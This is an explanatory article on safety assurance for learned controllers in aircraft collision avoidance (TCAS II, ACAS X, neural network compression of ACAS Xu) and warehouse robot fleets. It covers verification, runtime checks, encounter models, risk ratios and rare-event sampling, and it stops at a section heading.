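# Safety assurance of learned controllers in aircraft collision avoidance and warehouse robot fleets

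## What the two kinds of system do and what safety assurance means

An aircraft collision avoidance system uses on-board equipment to track nearby traffic and, in the last minute before a possible mid-air collision, instructs the pilot or autopilot how to manoeuvre. Warehouse fleet software directs hundreds or thousands of mobile robots through shared aisles so that they deliver goods without running into each other. Engineers traditionally wrote the decision rules for both by hand. Researchers and some companies now also use learned controllers, which are decision rules that a computer fits by training, usually as a neural network. Safety assurance means gathering enough evidence that such a system keeps the risk of harm acceptably low, and presenting that evidence to whoever has to accept the risk.

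### Aircraft: the last of three layers

Aviation keeps aircraft apart in three layers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes them from the perspective of the laboratories that developed much of the newer collision avoidance logic. The first layer, strategic separation, is built into airspace design and flight plans. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second, tactical separation, happens during the flight, when air traffic controllers issue instructions or, in less structured airspace, pilots keep clear of each other by sight ("see and avoid"). The final layer, collision avoidance, works independently of air traffic controllers and matters when the other two have failed.

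Engineers call the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder. The intruder may carry a system of its own. Airliners today use TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It first sounds a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the intruder. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre, such as a climb at a stated rate. Aerospace America reports that resolution advisories come about 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision.

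The warning has to come that early because the aircraft needs time to move far enough. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 25 feet each second. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the logic requires 400 feet between them when they pass. Descending 400 feet takes 16 seconds, and TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to begin the descent. The total is 21 seconds, plus the time the aircraft takes to build up its rate of descent.

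Pilots do not always respond as the logic assumes. According to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figures reported by The Air Current, an aviation news service, 65 percent of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70 percent with advisories to descend. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, attributes weak or late responses to surprise, the urge to confirm the threat by other means and the habit of waiting for an air traffic controller. Morast has a commercial interest, as an employee of a TCAS equipment maker who argues for additional cockpit traffic displays, but the five-second response time is an international standard.

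In their studies, engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Counting NMACs lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

Collisions between airliners are very rare. Worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the risk of a mid-air collision for jet transports fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours. At present traffic levels, that is about one collision every nine years worldwide. Jet transports had gone nine years without a mid-air collision when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. Private and other general aviation in the United States,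 which mostly flies without collision avoidance equipment, has a rate about 160 times higher, though the lack of equipment is only one of several reasons.

### Warehouses: a grid, a fleet and a coordinator

The basic warehouse robot is a low drive unit that docks under a set of shelves, called a pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where people or machines remove items or add stock. *DEEPFLEET* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes this arrangement and the sortation floor, where each robot carries a single package and uses a small conveyor belt to eject it at its drop-off point. Amazon runs hundreds of thousands of robots across both types of floor.

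The software represents the floor as a graph of marked locations, with arrows for the moves it allows between them. A robot can only drive forward by some number of locations, rotate, load, unload or wait. A central coordinator issues the tasks. With hundreds of robots on one floor, the difficulty is how they affect each other. One late robot delays those behind it, and queues spread. In the worst case, a group of robots ends in deadlock, where they are safe but block each other so that none can proceed.

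Warehouse robots may hit each other or spill their loads, which mostly causes financial losses and delays. They may also hit people, and how exposed people are depends on the layout. On a closed drive-unit floor, people work at stations along the edge and go inside only to repair a robot or clear a fallen item. Other robots share open floor with staff. Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026) describes a new version of one such robot, Proteus, which moves freely and takes orders in plain language, with European deployment planned for 2027.

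### Policies and small neural networks

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. It can be a set of written if-then rules, a large table with an entry for each situation, or a neural network that computes the action from numbers describing the situation.

The networks in this field are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The last layer gives a score for each possible action, and the controller takes the action with the best score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are close to the desired ones.

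An invented controller with one input shows the mechanism. Let h be the height of the intruder above the ownship in hundreds of feet, negative if the intruder is below. Two units compute u = max(0, h) and v = max(0, −h). The output layer forms three scores from them, and the highest wins:

| Intruder | No advisory: u + v | Climb: 6 − u | Descend: 6 − v | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 ft above | 2 | 4 | 6 | Descend |
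| 200 ft below | 2 | 6 | 4 | Climb |
| 700 ft above | 7 | −1 | 6 | No advisory |

Each unit is either "on", passing its sum along, or "off", giving zero. The whole network computes a single linear formula until a unit switches, and then it computes a different one. The toy example switches at h = 0, where the advice jumps from "descend" for an intruder one foot above to "climb" for an intruder one foot below.

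Research networks for aircraft are larger but still tiny by the standards of modern AI. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that three to five layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each gave their design the best balance of size and accuracy. Even so, a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of units on and off, and nobody can determine its policy by reading the weights as a reviewer could read written rules.

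### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking whether a system that meets them does its job in the real airspace or warehouse. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. The literature uses the first two terms loosely. For example, Katz and colleagues use "validation" for the whole programme of simulations and flight tests.

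Suppose the toy controller has one requirement, that it never advise a climb when the intruder is above. A test checks the controller's answer at one height, say 200 feet, while a proof covers every height. Whenever h is positive, v is zero, so "descend" scores 6 and "climb" scores 6 − h, which is always less. The toy therefore passes verification, but it would still be a terrible collision avoidance system. An intruder 700 feet above and descending at 2,000 feet per minute will reach the ownship's height in 21 seconds, and the controller gives no advisory because its only input is height. The proof is sound, but the requirement was too weak. Much of the argument about real controllers is also about whether the proved property was the one that mattered.

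Tests and proofs are mostly done before a system enters service. During operation, runtime checks use a separate component to watch the controller and block or replace any output that breaks a condition, such as "climb" while the intruder is above. The fourth kind of evidence is the record of the development process, which includes where the training data came from, what range of operating conditions they cover, who checked the trained network, and what they checked it against. An auditor can trace each line of hand-written code back to a requirement but cannot do the same for a weight in a network, so assurance of a learned controller depends more on the record of how its weights were produced.

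None of these methods is enough alone. Christensen and colleagues cite a systematic review of certification methods for machine learning, which concluded that formal verification (proof), runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each address only some of the objectives. Statistical testing is limited in aviation because, at the present rate, the world's jet traffic would produce only about one collision every nine years. Engineers therefore cannot tell from service experience alone whether a new system has slightly increased that rate. They have to rely on simulated encounters, whose value depends on how well they match real traffic.

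The approval process also differs. Industry committees agree on a performance standard for collision avoidance equipment, and aviation authorities then approve the equipment and its installation on particular aircraft types. Warehouse robots fall under machinery law and industrial safety standards, which focus on functions that protect people.

### A robot can usually stop

The two problems differ most in what the machine can do when its controller fails. A warehouse robot can usually stop. It waits routinely in normal operation, and it is safe standing still as long as it had room to brake and the other robots treat its location as occupied. This allows a simple safeguard, a trusted component that guarantees every robot can always brake before the next occupied location. With that guarantee, a bad learned planner causes delay and perhaps deadlock, but no collision. The guarantee has limits,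 since a heavily loaded robot needs distance to brake and a person can step into that distance.

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so holding its present course is also a choice, and it may be fatal. An encounter can also reach a point where no action helps. Katz and colleagues show a simplified avoidance policy in which the best output during the last moments is no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would prevent the collision. A safeguard that activates only then has no safe action to switch to. Evidence about an aircraft controller therefore has to cover the encounter from its start and include the consequences of the controller's choices, even during the seconds before the pilot reacts.

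Issuing no advisory is not a safe default either. TCAS suppresses all resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground, partly to keep aircraft from manoeuvring away from traffic on a parallel approach or still on the runway. The Washington collision, which killed 67 people, happened at about 300 feet. According to The Air Current, the airliner's crew received a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory, and US accident investigators found that the system had worked as its standards prescribe.

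Small drones and electric air taxis that can hover are a partial exception. They can stop, as warehouse robots do, but an intruder could still fly into them. The studies that Katz and colleagues review found that changing speed had limited benefit in the short time available for collision avoidance, and that changing it earlier, to keep aircraft apart, was more promising.

### What is in use in late 2026

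No airliner relies on a neural network to avoid a collision. The latest installed standard, TCAS II version 7.1, uses hand-written rules. Its designated successor, ACAS X, replaces them with a logic table that stores the cost of each possible advisory in each situation. The standardised table is computed by numerical optimisation over a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, although press accounts often describe ACAS X as AI or machine learning. The table is fixed, and anyone with the file can inspect it entry by entry.

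Adoption of ACAS X has been slow. The FAA issued its standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large passenger aircraft, in 2020, and stopped taking applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. Speaking for the FAA, Maggard (2023) told manufacturers in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa product as of September 2023. The Air Current still found no certified commercial version in early 2026. FlightGlobal reports that European Union law now accepts either TCAS II or ACAS Xa on larger aircraft. In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), Morast expects ACAS Xa to enter service only between 2035 and 2040 unless the US Congress speeds up the process, and says certification of the version for uncrewed aircraft is planned for 2027.

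The neural network versions are further away still. Researchers built them because the full tables are too large for the memory of current avionics. Christensen and colleagues recount that early proofs about such networks dealt with prototypes for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. Some later studies instead use HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source proofs of concept for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance, modelled on early ACAS X prototypes.

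On September 21, 2026, the FAA began using an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to predict and reduce flight disruptions at three Washington-area airports, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (2026). SMART is an air traffic planning tool, used well before a collision avoidance system would issue a resolution advisory. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the air traffic controllers' union had no part in its design or testing.

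Learned models are closer to daily operations in warehouses. Amazon's DeepFleet models learn from the recorded movements of its working fleet and forecast where robots will go and where congestion will form. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, an Amazon announcement (Greenawalt, 2025), lists DeepFleet among the company's recent advances for its operations. The technical paper, however, demonstrates only forecasting, and presents adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications the models should eventually support.

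## How aircraft avoidance logic is computed and compressed into neural networks

Most neural networks proposed for aircraft collision avoidance are copies of a numeric table that engineers computed to replace the hand-written rules of TCAS II.

### The rules of TCAS II

TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and works out each one's distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then extends its own flight path and each of theirs in a straight line at their current speeds. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set limits, it prepares a resolution advisory.

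*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how the system's logic selects a manoeuvre. The logic first chooses the sense, up or down. To do this, it projects both a climb and a descent, each with a five-second pilot delay followed by a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It assumes that the intruder keeps its current vertical rate, and selects the sense that gives the greater vertical separation at the closest approach.

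The logic then projects the aircraft's path under each advisory of that sense and picks the weakest one that still leaves the required separation. In one example, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute will pass above an intruder, and slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough to leave 400 feet between them. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb". TCAS never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too coarse to show which way to turn.

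Many further rules supplement this core. They cover sensor noise, slow pilots, and strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory already in force. Katz and colleagues write that changing any of these rules can affect collision risk and alert rates in far-reaching ways that are hard to predict. The rules interact because an advisory changes the flight path that every other rule works on a second later.

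On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, after people behaved in a way the rules did not cover. The aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before impact, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. Both aircraft descended, and the collision killed 71 people.

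A reversal of the two advisories would probably have saved them. The version of TCAS then in service allowed one only under four conditions:

- The aircraft starting the reversal had to have priority, which went to the lower transponder address.
- Its current advisory had to look inadequate.
- The reversed advisory had to look adequate.
- The two aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in height.

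The Russian aircraft had priority. Although it was descending, its TCAS kept projecting the climb it had advised, which looked adequate until the last few seconds. Kuchar and Drumm add that the outcome would probably have been the same if the DHL aircraft had had priority, because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude throughout. Engineers had included the 100-foot condition to prevent reversals just as two aircraft cross in altitude.

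Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, proposed dropping that condition and projecting an aircraft's actual vertical motion whenever its crew was not following the advisory. Even this fix needed a long study, because a reversal reduces separation in many encounters.

Pilots often don't respond to advisories as TCAS's design assumes, and Überlingen was an extreme case. Kuchar and Drumm report that in eight months of radar monitoring around Boston, only 13 percent of pilot responses to climb advisories were as quick and strong as assumed. Another 63 percent were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 24 percent were in the wrong direction, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary.

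The rules also produce many unnecessary alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) found that about half of the resolution advisories recorded in the United States over several years came from aircraft passing each other with a normal 500 feet of vertical separation in visual conditions.

### Computing the ACAS X table

Engineers compute the ACAS X table from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a penalty for each undesirable event. They describe each situation, or state, with few variables because every added variable enlarges the table. The vertical logic uses five: the relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and tau, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Tau summarizes the horizontal geometry, which a climb or descent cannot change. The horizontal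 logic uses seven: the range, the bearing, the relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and tau, which here is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

These states are part of a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions made in sequence. The process consists of the states, the possible actions, a transition model giving the probability of each next state, and a cost (or, with the sign reversed, a reward) for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include the previous advisory, because otherwise the model could not penalize reversing it.

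The transition model includes the uncertainty that TCAS leaves out of its projections. The intruder accelerates at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones and no preferred direction. The pilot's delay is also random, with a fixed chance each second that the pilot starts to respond. A chance of one in five gives an average delay of five seconds. An earlier version of the method assumed that pilots respond the same way to every alert. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, replaced this with a probabilistic response, because the logic can be less safe when pilots deviate from the fixed one.

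The costs are large for a near mid-air collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The table stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and advisory a, which is the expected total cost of issuing a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the minimum over the advisories a′ available there.

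An example with invented numbers shows how the logic weighs alerts against collisions. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1, an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and this is the last second in which an alert can still help. In state A, the risk of collision is 0.005 without an alert and 0.002 with one. The expected penalty is 0.005 for waiting and 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 for alerting, so the logic waits. In state B, the risk is 0.05 without an alert and again 0.002 with one. The expected penalty for alerting is still 0.012, which is now less than the 0.05 for waiting, so the logic alerts. With these penalties, the logic alerts only if doing so lowers the risk by more than 0.01, which amounts to accepting up to 100 alerts for each collision prevented.

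In a state one second earlier, waiting leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.012 = 0.0078. The penalty for alerting at once is at least 0.01, so it is better to wait and see which state comes next.

Dynamic programming repeats this step backwards from the moment of potential collision until every state has its costs. It doesn't need to list whole flight paths, because the costs stored for each state already account for everything that may follow. Kochenderfer and colleagues report up to 10 million states, with more possible paths through them than there are particles in the universe. The calculation took about ten minutes on a single processor thread and produced a table of about 300 MB.

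The finished policy surprised some people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the intruder is at nearly the same height, the table often delays the alert, as in the example, until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. TCAS does not delay alerts in this way. In other states, when an aircraft is already climbing towards the intruder's height, the table gives an advisory to keep climbing past that height, because too little time remains to pass below.

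The logic is optimal only for the chosen model and cost function. Katz and colleagues report that developers tuned ACAS X for 15 months, alternating between simulation and changes to the logic. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested issued over a third more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because its model did not explicitly include those approaches.

### From the table to an advisory

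Because the exact state is uncertain in flight, the ACAS X tracker supplies a belief, which is a set of possible states with a probability for each. ACAS X averages the table's costs over the belief for each advisory and picks the one with the lowest average, a method called QMDP.

Suppose the tracker gives an 80 percent chance of state A above and a 20 percent chance of state B. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.014, while alerting has a cost of 0.012 in both states. The logic therefore alerts, even though waiting is better in the more likely state. TCAS uses a single best estimate, so it cannot account for the less likely state in this way. QMDP also simplifies the problem, because the optimisation that produces its table assumes the state is always known, and uncertainty about the state enters only at lookup.

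Some requirements are awkward to build into the optimisation. ACAS X handles them with online costs, which it adds to the table's values during lookup. For example, a high online cost on "descend" near the ground suppresses that advisory.

Online costs also keep two equipped aircraft from choosing conflicting manoeuvres. The aircraft with the lower transponder address leads, choosing first and sending a short message such as "do not climb". The follower then puts a large cost on every climb. TCAS uses the same leader-follower scheme, so the two systems can work together.

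Coordinating turns is harder. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, such as both to the right, but when one aircraft overtakes another, the two should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best message is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore looks up its message in a second table, which engineers computed with another Markov decision process whose actions are the messages.

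With several intruders, ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory for each intruder and picks the advisory whose worst cost across all intruders is lowest. The literature calls this max-min fusion because it uses scores, where higher is better, instead of costs. Suppose two intruders are equally close on the left and right. Turning towards either one has a cost of 0.30 for that intruder and 0.02 for the other, and flying straight has a cost of 0.10 for each. The worst cost of either turn is 0.30, so the aircraft flies straight. TCAS instead finds an advisory for each intruder and applies further rules if the advisories conflict.

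The same method has produced a family of systems. ACAS Xa uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS II, and its standard also covers ACAS Xo, which is for special procedures such as operations on closely spaced runways. The other versions combine gentler climbs and descents with turns, because their aircraft may not climb as well as an airliner. According to *ACAS X*, an overview by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft and ACAS sXu is for small ones. ACAS Xr is for helicopters and electric aircraft that take off vertically (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023, *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*). It is the least finished version, and the European standards body EUROCAE released a draft standard for comment only in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026).

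### Compressing the horizontal table

The vertical table was small enough for ordinary compression. The horizontal table of ACAS Xu has two more variables and takes up hundreds of gigabytes uncompressed. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180. That reduced table still held 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and needed more than 2 GB.

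They estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit older avionics. Newer units have more memory, but still not enough. Christensen and colleagues report 512 MB in the latest variants of one flight management computer. Larger memory chips are easy to buy, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues approximated the table with a neural network that had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters. The network took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size, and changed the best advisory in about 2 percent of states. They also tried folding the table along its left-right symmetry and merging nearly identical parts. The most accurate result took up 813 MB, while the smallest took up 173 MB and changed the best advisory in nearly 12 percent of states. Decision trees of up to 100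 MB changed it in more than 6 percent.

That accuracy depended on how the team measured error during training. The usual measure, mean squared error, reflects only the size of each error. Suppose the table scores a left turn at −2.0 and a right turn at −2.1, and the aircraft takes the turn with the higher score. A network that outputs −2.1 for left and −2.0 for right is off by only 0.1 on each score, but it turns the aircraft right instead of left. Errors of the same size would leave the decision unchanged if the network output −1.9 for left and −2.2 for right.

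Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The penalty factor is four times greater for the best advisory because the other advisories outnumber it four to one. With this loss, the network kept 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 percent under ordinary squared error.

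The asymmetric loss helps the network preserve the table's best advisory but does little to preserve the order of the others. In the first network, the best advisory differed from the table's in about 2 percent of states, but the top two differed in 24 percent. This matters because belief averaging, online costs and max-min fusion all use the full set of scores.

### How the copies performed

Julian and colleagues first compared the single large network with the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The network reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 18 percent, from 1.55 to 1.27 per 10,000 encounters. It also issued slightly fewer alerts and reversals.

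The network could outperform the table it copied because the table holds values only at grid points. The prototype used the nearest point for everything in between, which gave its alerting regions jagged edges. The network's output varies smoothly, so it alerted a few seconds earlier in some encounters. However, the encounter set concentrated on near misses, and Julian, Lopez and colleagues caution in the earlier paper that the drop in alerts might not hold across a broader sample of traffic.

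The large network was also about 50 times slower than the table. A collision avoidance system may have to handle 30 intruders, with several possible states for each, within one second, so Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of tau. Only one runs for any given state. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the version that verification researchers later adopted as a benchmark, in which each network has six layers of 50 units. The 2018 paper used 45 units per layer.

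The small networks ran slightly faster than the table, and their policy plots looked much like the table's. But in 10 million new encounters, the first set of networks had 25 percent more near mid-air collisions than the table. The team needed two corrections to remove the difference. This comparison used an updated table, so the table's figures differ from those in the first test.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
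| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updated table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After also training with online costs | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The jump came from a penalty that discouraged the system from ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty switched on abruptly at the edge of a band of states. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they fitted this edge badly, and training them to fit it made their scores less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output using a formula.

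The second problem was a side effect of the asymmetric loss, which had widened the gap between the best and second-best advisories. As a result, online costs meant to change which of the two was chosen were often too small to do so. The team fixed this by adding the online costs before choosing the "best" advisory for the loss.

The final networks had about 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could well be chance. This supports the claim that the networks perform about as well as the table at a thousandth of the size, but it is weaker evidence that they are safer. They also still reversed their advice more often than the table. Bak and Tran later found encounters in which the benchmark networks lead to a collision. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets store a network's known errors so that it cannot act on them.

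### Learning without a table

All of these networks learned by supervised training, with the table supplying the correct scores for every example. Reinforcement learning does not use the table. A program flies simulated encounters, receives penalties for any resulting collisions and alerts, and adjusts its network to make choices with lower penalties more likely. The underlying decision problem can be the same Markov decision process, but dynamic programming works through every state on the grid, while a reinforcement learner estimates penalties from the encounters it experiences.

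Julian, Lopez and colleagues named reinforcement learning as a next step. Computing a table, thinning it and then training a network takes so long that it is hard to compare different cost functions or aircraft models. A controller trained directly by reinforcement learning would skip the first two stages and need no grid.

In a 2025 review of the field, Katz and colleagues describe such techniques as often brittle and in need of careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe. One likely difficulty is that failures become rarer as the controller improves. At the rate of the final networks above, a learner would meet one near mid-air collision in about 6,900 encounters, so its training has to deliberately target dangerous situations.

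Engineers can check a compressed network by running it on all 120 million grid states and counting every disagreement with the table. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no table to compare against, so they have to judge it by its results in simulation and by whatever requirements they can state and prove separately.

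## Testing the logic in simulated encounters and in flight

A simulation needs only a controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers can test hand-written rules, an optimised table and a neural network in the same way. They generate encounters between two aircraft, run each one with and without the avoidance system, and count the near mid-air collisions in each case.

### Building encounters from radar tracks

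An encounter model is a probability distribution over the ways aircraft meet at close range. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) built one for US airspace in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, and later studies of TCAS and ACAS X relied on it. The researchers filtered nine months of radar data, covering more than 24 million flight hours, to find 393,077 encounters of the kind that TCAS should resolve.

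The model consists of two Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of the variables pointing to it. For example, an arrow from altitude to speed means that speed has a separate set of probabilities for each altitude band, so high-flying aircraft in the model are usually fast, as they are in the radar data. Algorithms can learn the arrows and the tables from the radar tracks.

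The initial network describes the start of an encounter. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) compares models in which this network's variables are the geographic domain, airspace class, altitude layer, speed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. The transition network gives the probabilities of the next second's acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. To generate a flight, the software draws a starting state from the initial network and applies the transition network second by second. Older models permitted only one manoeuvre per encounter, but aircraft in the newer ones can change their vertical rate or turn rate at any moment.

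The correlated model applies when both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller who sees two aircraft converging may redirect one or both, so their paths depend on each other and the model must generate them together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers aircraft that fly by sight and may have no contact with a controller. This model generates each path independently and then combines the two into an encounter.

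Choosing the wrong model of aircraft flight can distort a simulated test. Underhill and Weinert generated a million three-minute flights from each of several uncorrelated models and concluded that the models are not interchangeable. Helicopter flights and flights from the older general model started in the same combination of airspace class and altitude layer only 50 percent of the time. More than half of the helicopter observations were between 500 and 1,200 feet above the ground, compared with less than a quarter for other aircraft. The two groups moved similarly, overlapping by 88 percent in acceleration, 93 percent in vertical rate and 95 percent in turn rate.

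The older models also stop at 500 feet, because ground radar is too imprecise below that. Newer ones use the positions that aircraft broadcast and go down to 50 feet. The Washington collision of January 2025 happened at about 300 feet, an altitude the older models don't cover.

### The risk ratio

The standard safety measure compares the same encounters with and without the system:

risk ratio = P(NMAC | encounter, with the system) / P(NMAC | encounter, without it)

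A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. Katz and colleagues quote an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do and both pilots respond. These factors correspond to risk ratios of about 1/8 = 0.125 and 1/62 = 0.016.

The estimate comes from *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), which simulated 500,000 encounters from the US correlated model. Without TCAS, about 3 in 1,000 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. The table gives the paper's results for version 7.0 next to earlier results from a European encounter model.

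| Equipment and response | Risk ratio, US model | Reduction factor, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 8 | 23.1% |
| Both have TCAS, both pilots respond | 1.61% | 62 | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 10 | 23.1% |

Version 7.1 lowered the three US figures slightly, to 12.29, 1.59 and 9.61 percent.

The last row shows that if one pilot ignores the advisory, a second TCAS unit adds little in the US model and nothing in the European one. The factor of 62 also depends on both pilots responding with the speed and strength that the TCAS logic is designed for. Few pilots responded that way in the Boston radar data described earlier, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

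When only one aircraft carried TCAS, the same logic had almost twice the risk ratio in the European model as in the US one. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to climbing and descending traffic, which makes it harder to track an intruder's altitude. Between 60 and 75 percent of aircraft in the US model were flying level, compared with 35 to 55 percent in the European one. Within the US model, the risk ratio was 10.8 percent against level intruders and 16.1 percent against the rest. A system's risk ratio can therefore change with the mix of traffic.

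The risk ratio also leaves out how often encounters happen. The US data had one encounter per 61 flight hours and the European data had one per 432. Although its risk ratio was lower, the modelled US airspace had more near mid-air collisions per flight hour.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Suppose engineers simulate N encounters, each with probability p of ending in a near mid-air collision. They expect Np collisions, and chance makes the count vary by about √(Np). The relative error of their estimate is therefore

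√(Np) / Np = 1/√(Np)

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures in the sample. With 100 failures the error is about 10 percent, and with 10,000 it is about 1 percent. When both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond, p is about 0.003 × 0.016, or 1 in 20,000, so collecting 100 failures takes about 2 million encounters. If p were one in a billion, it would take 100 billion encounters.

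If a system completes N encounters without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on p, its probability of failure per encounter, is about 3/N. This is because the probability of N clean encounters is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−Np), which falls to 5 percent when Np is about 3. A thousand clean encounters therefore show only that p is probably below 0.003, which is roughly the risk in the US model with no avoidance system.

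Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each encounter x gets a weight

w(x) = probability of x in the encounter model / probability of x in the sampling distribution

and the estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failed encounters, divided by N.

In an invented example, 1 percent of encounters in the model pass within 500 feet horizontally, and the engineers raise this share to 95 percent in the samples. Each close encounter then has a weight of 0.01/0.95 = 0.0105, and each other encounter has a weight of 0.99/0.05 = 19.8. If the only failures among 1,000 samples are 19 close encounters, the estimated failure probability is 19 × 0.0105/1,000 = 0.0002. Direct sampling would have produced a failure in only about one of every five batches of 1,000.

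Because of the large weights, a single failure among the distant encounters would add 19.8/1,000, or about 0.02, and make the estimate a hundred times larger. The method remains correct on average, but its estimates vary widely when the engineers have guessed wrongly about where failures happen.

Espindle and colleagues guarded against this by first running a million ordinary encounters to see where TCAS failed. They then chose a distribution in which, if nobody intervened, the aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally in 95 percent of encounters and within 100 feet vertically in almost half. Direct and importance sampling both converged on a risk of 0.0030 without TCAS, but importance sampling needed only a fraction of the samples.

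The cross-entropy method chooses the distribution automatically. It samples encounters from a broad distribution, selects those that came closest to failure, and adjusts the distribution's parameters to make such encounters more likely. It repeats these steps until failures are common, and the weights again correct the final estimate. But if the starting distribution produces only one kind of near-failure, later rounds may concentrate on that kind and miss others.

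### Searching for the most likely failure

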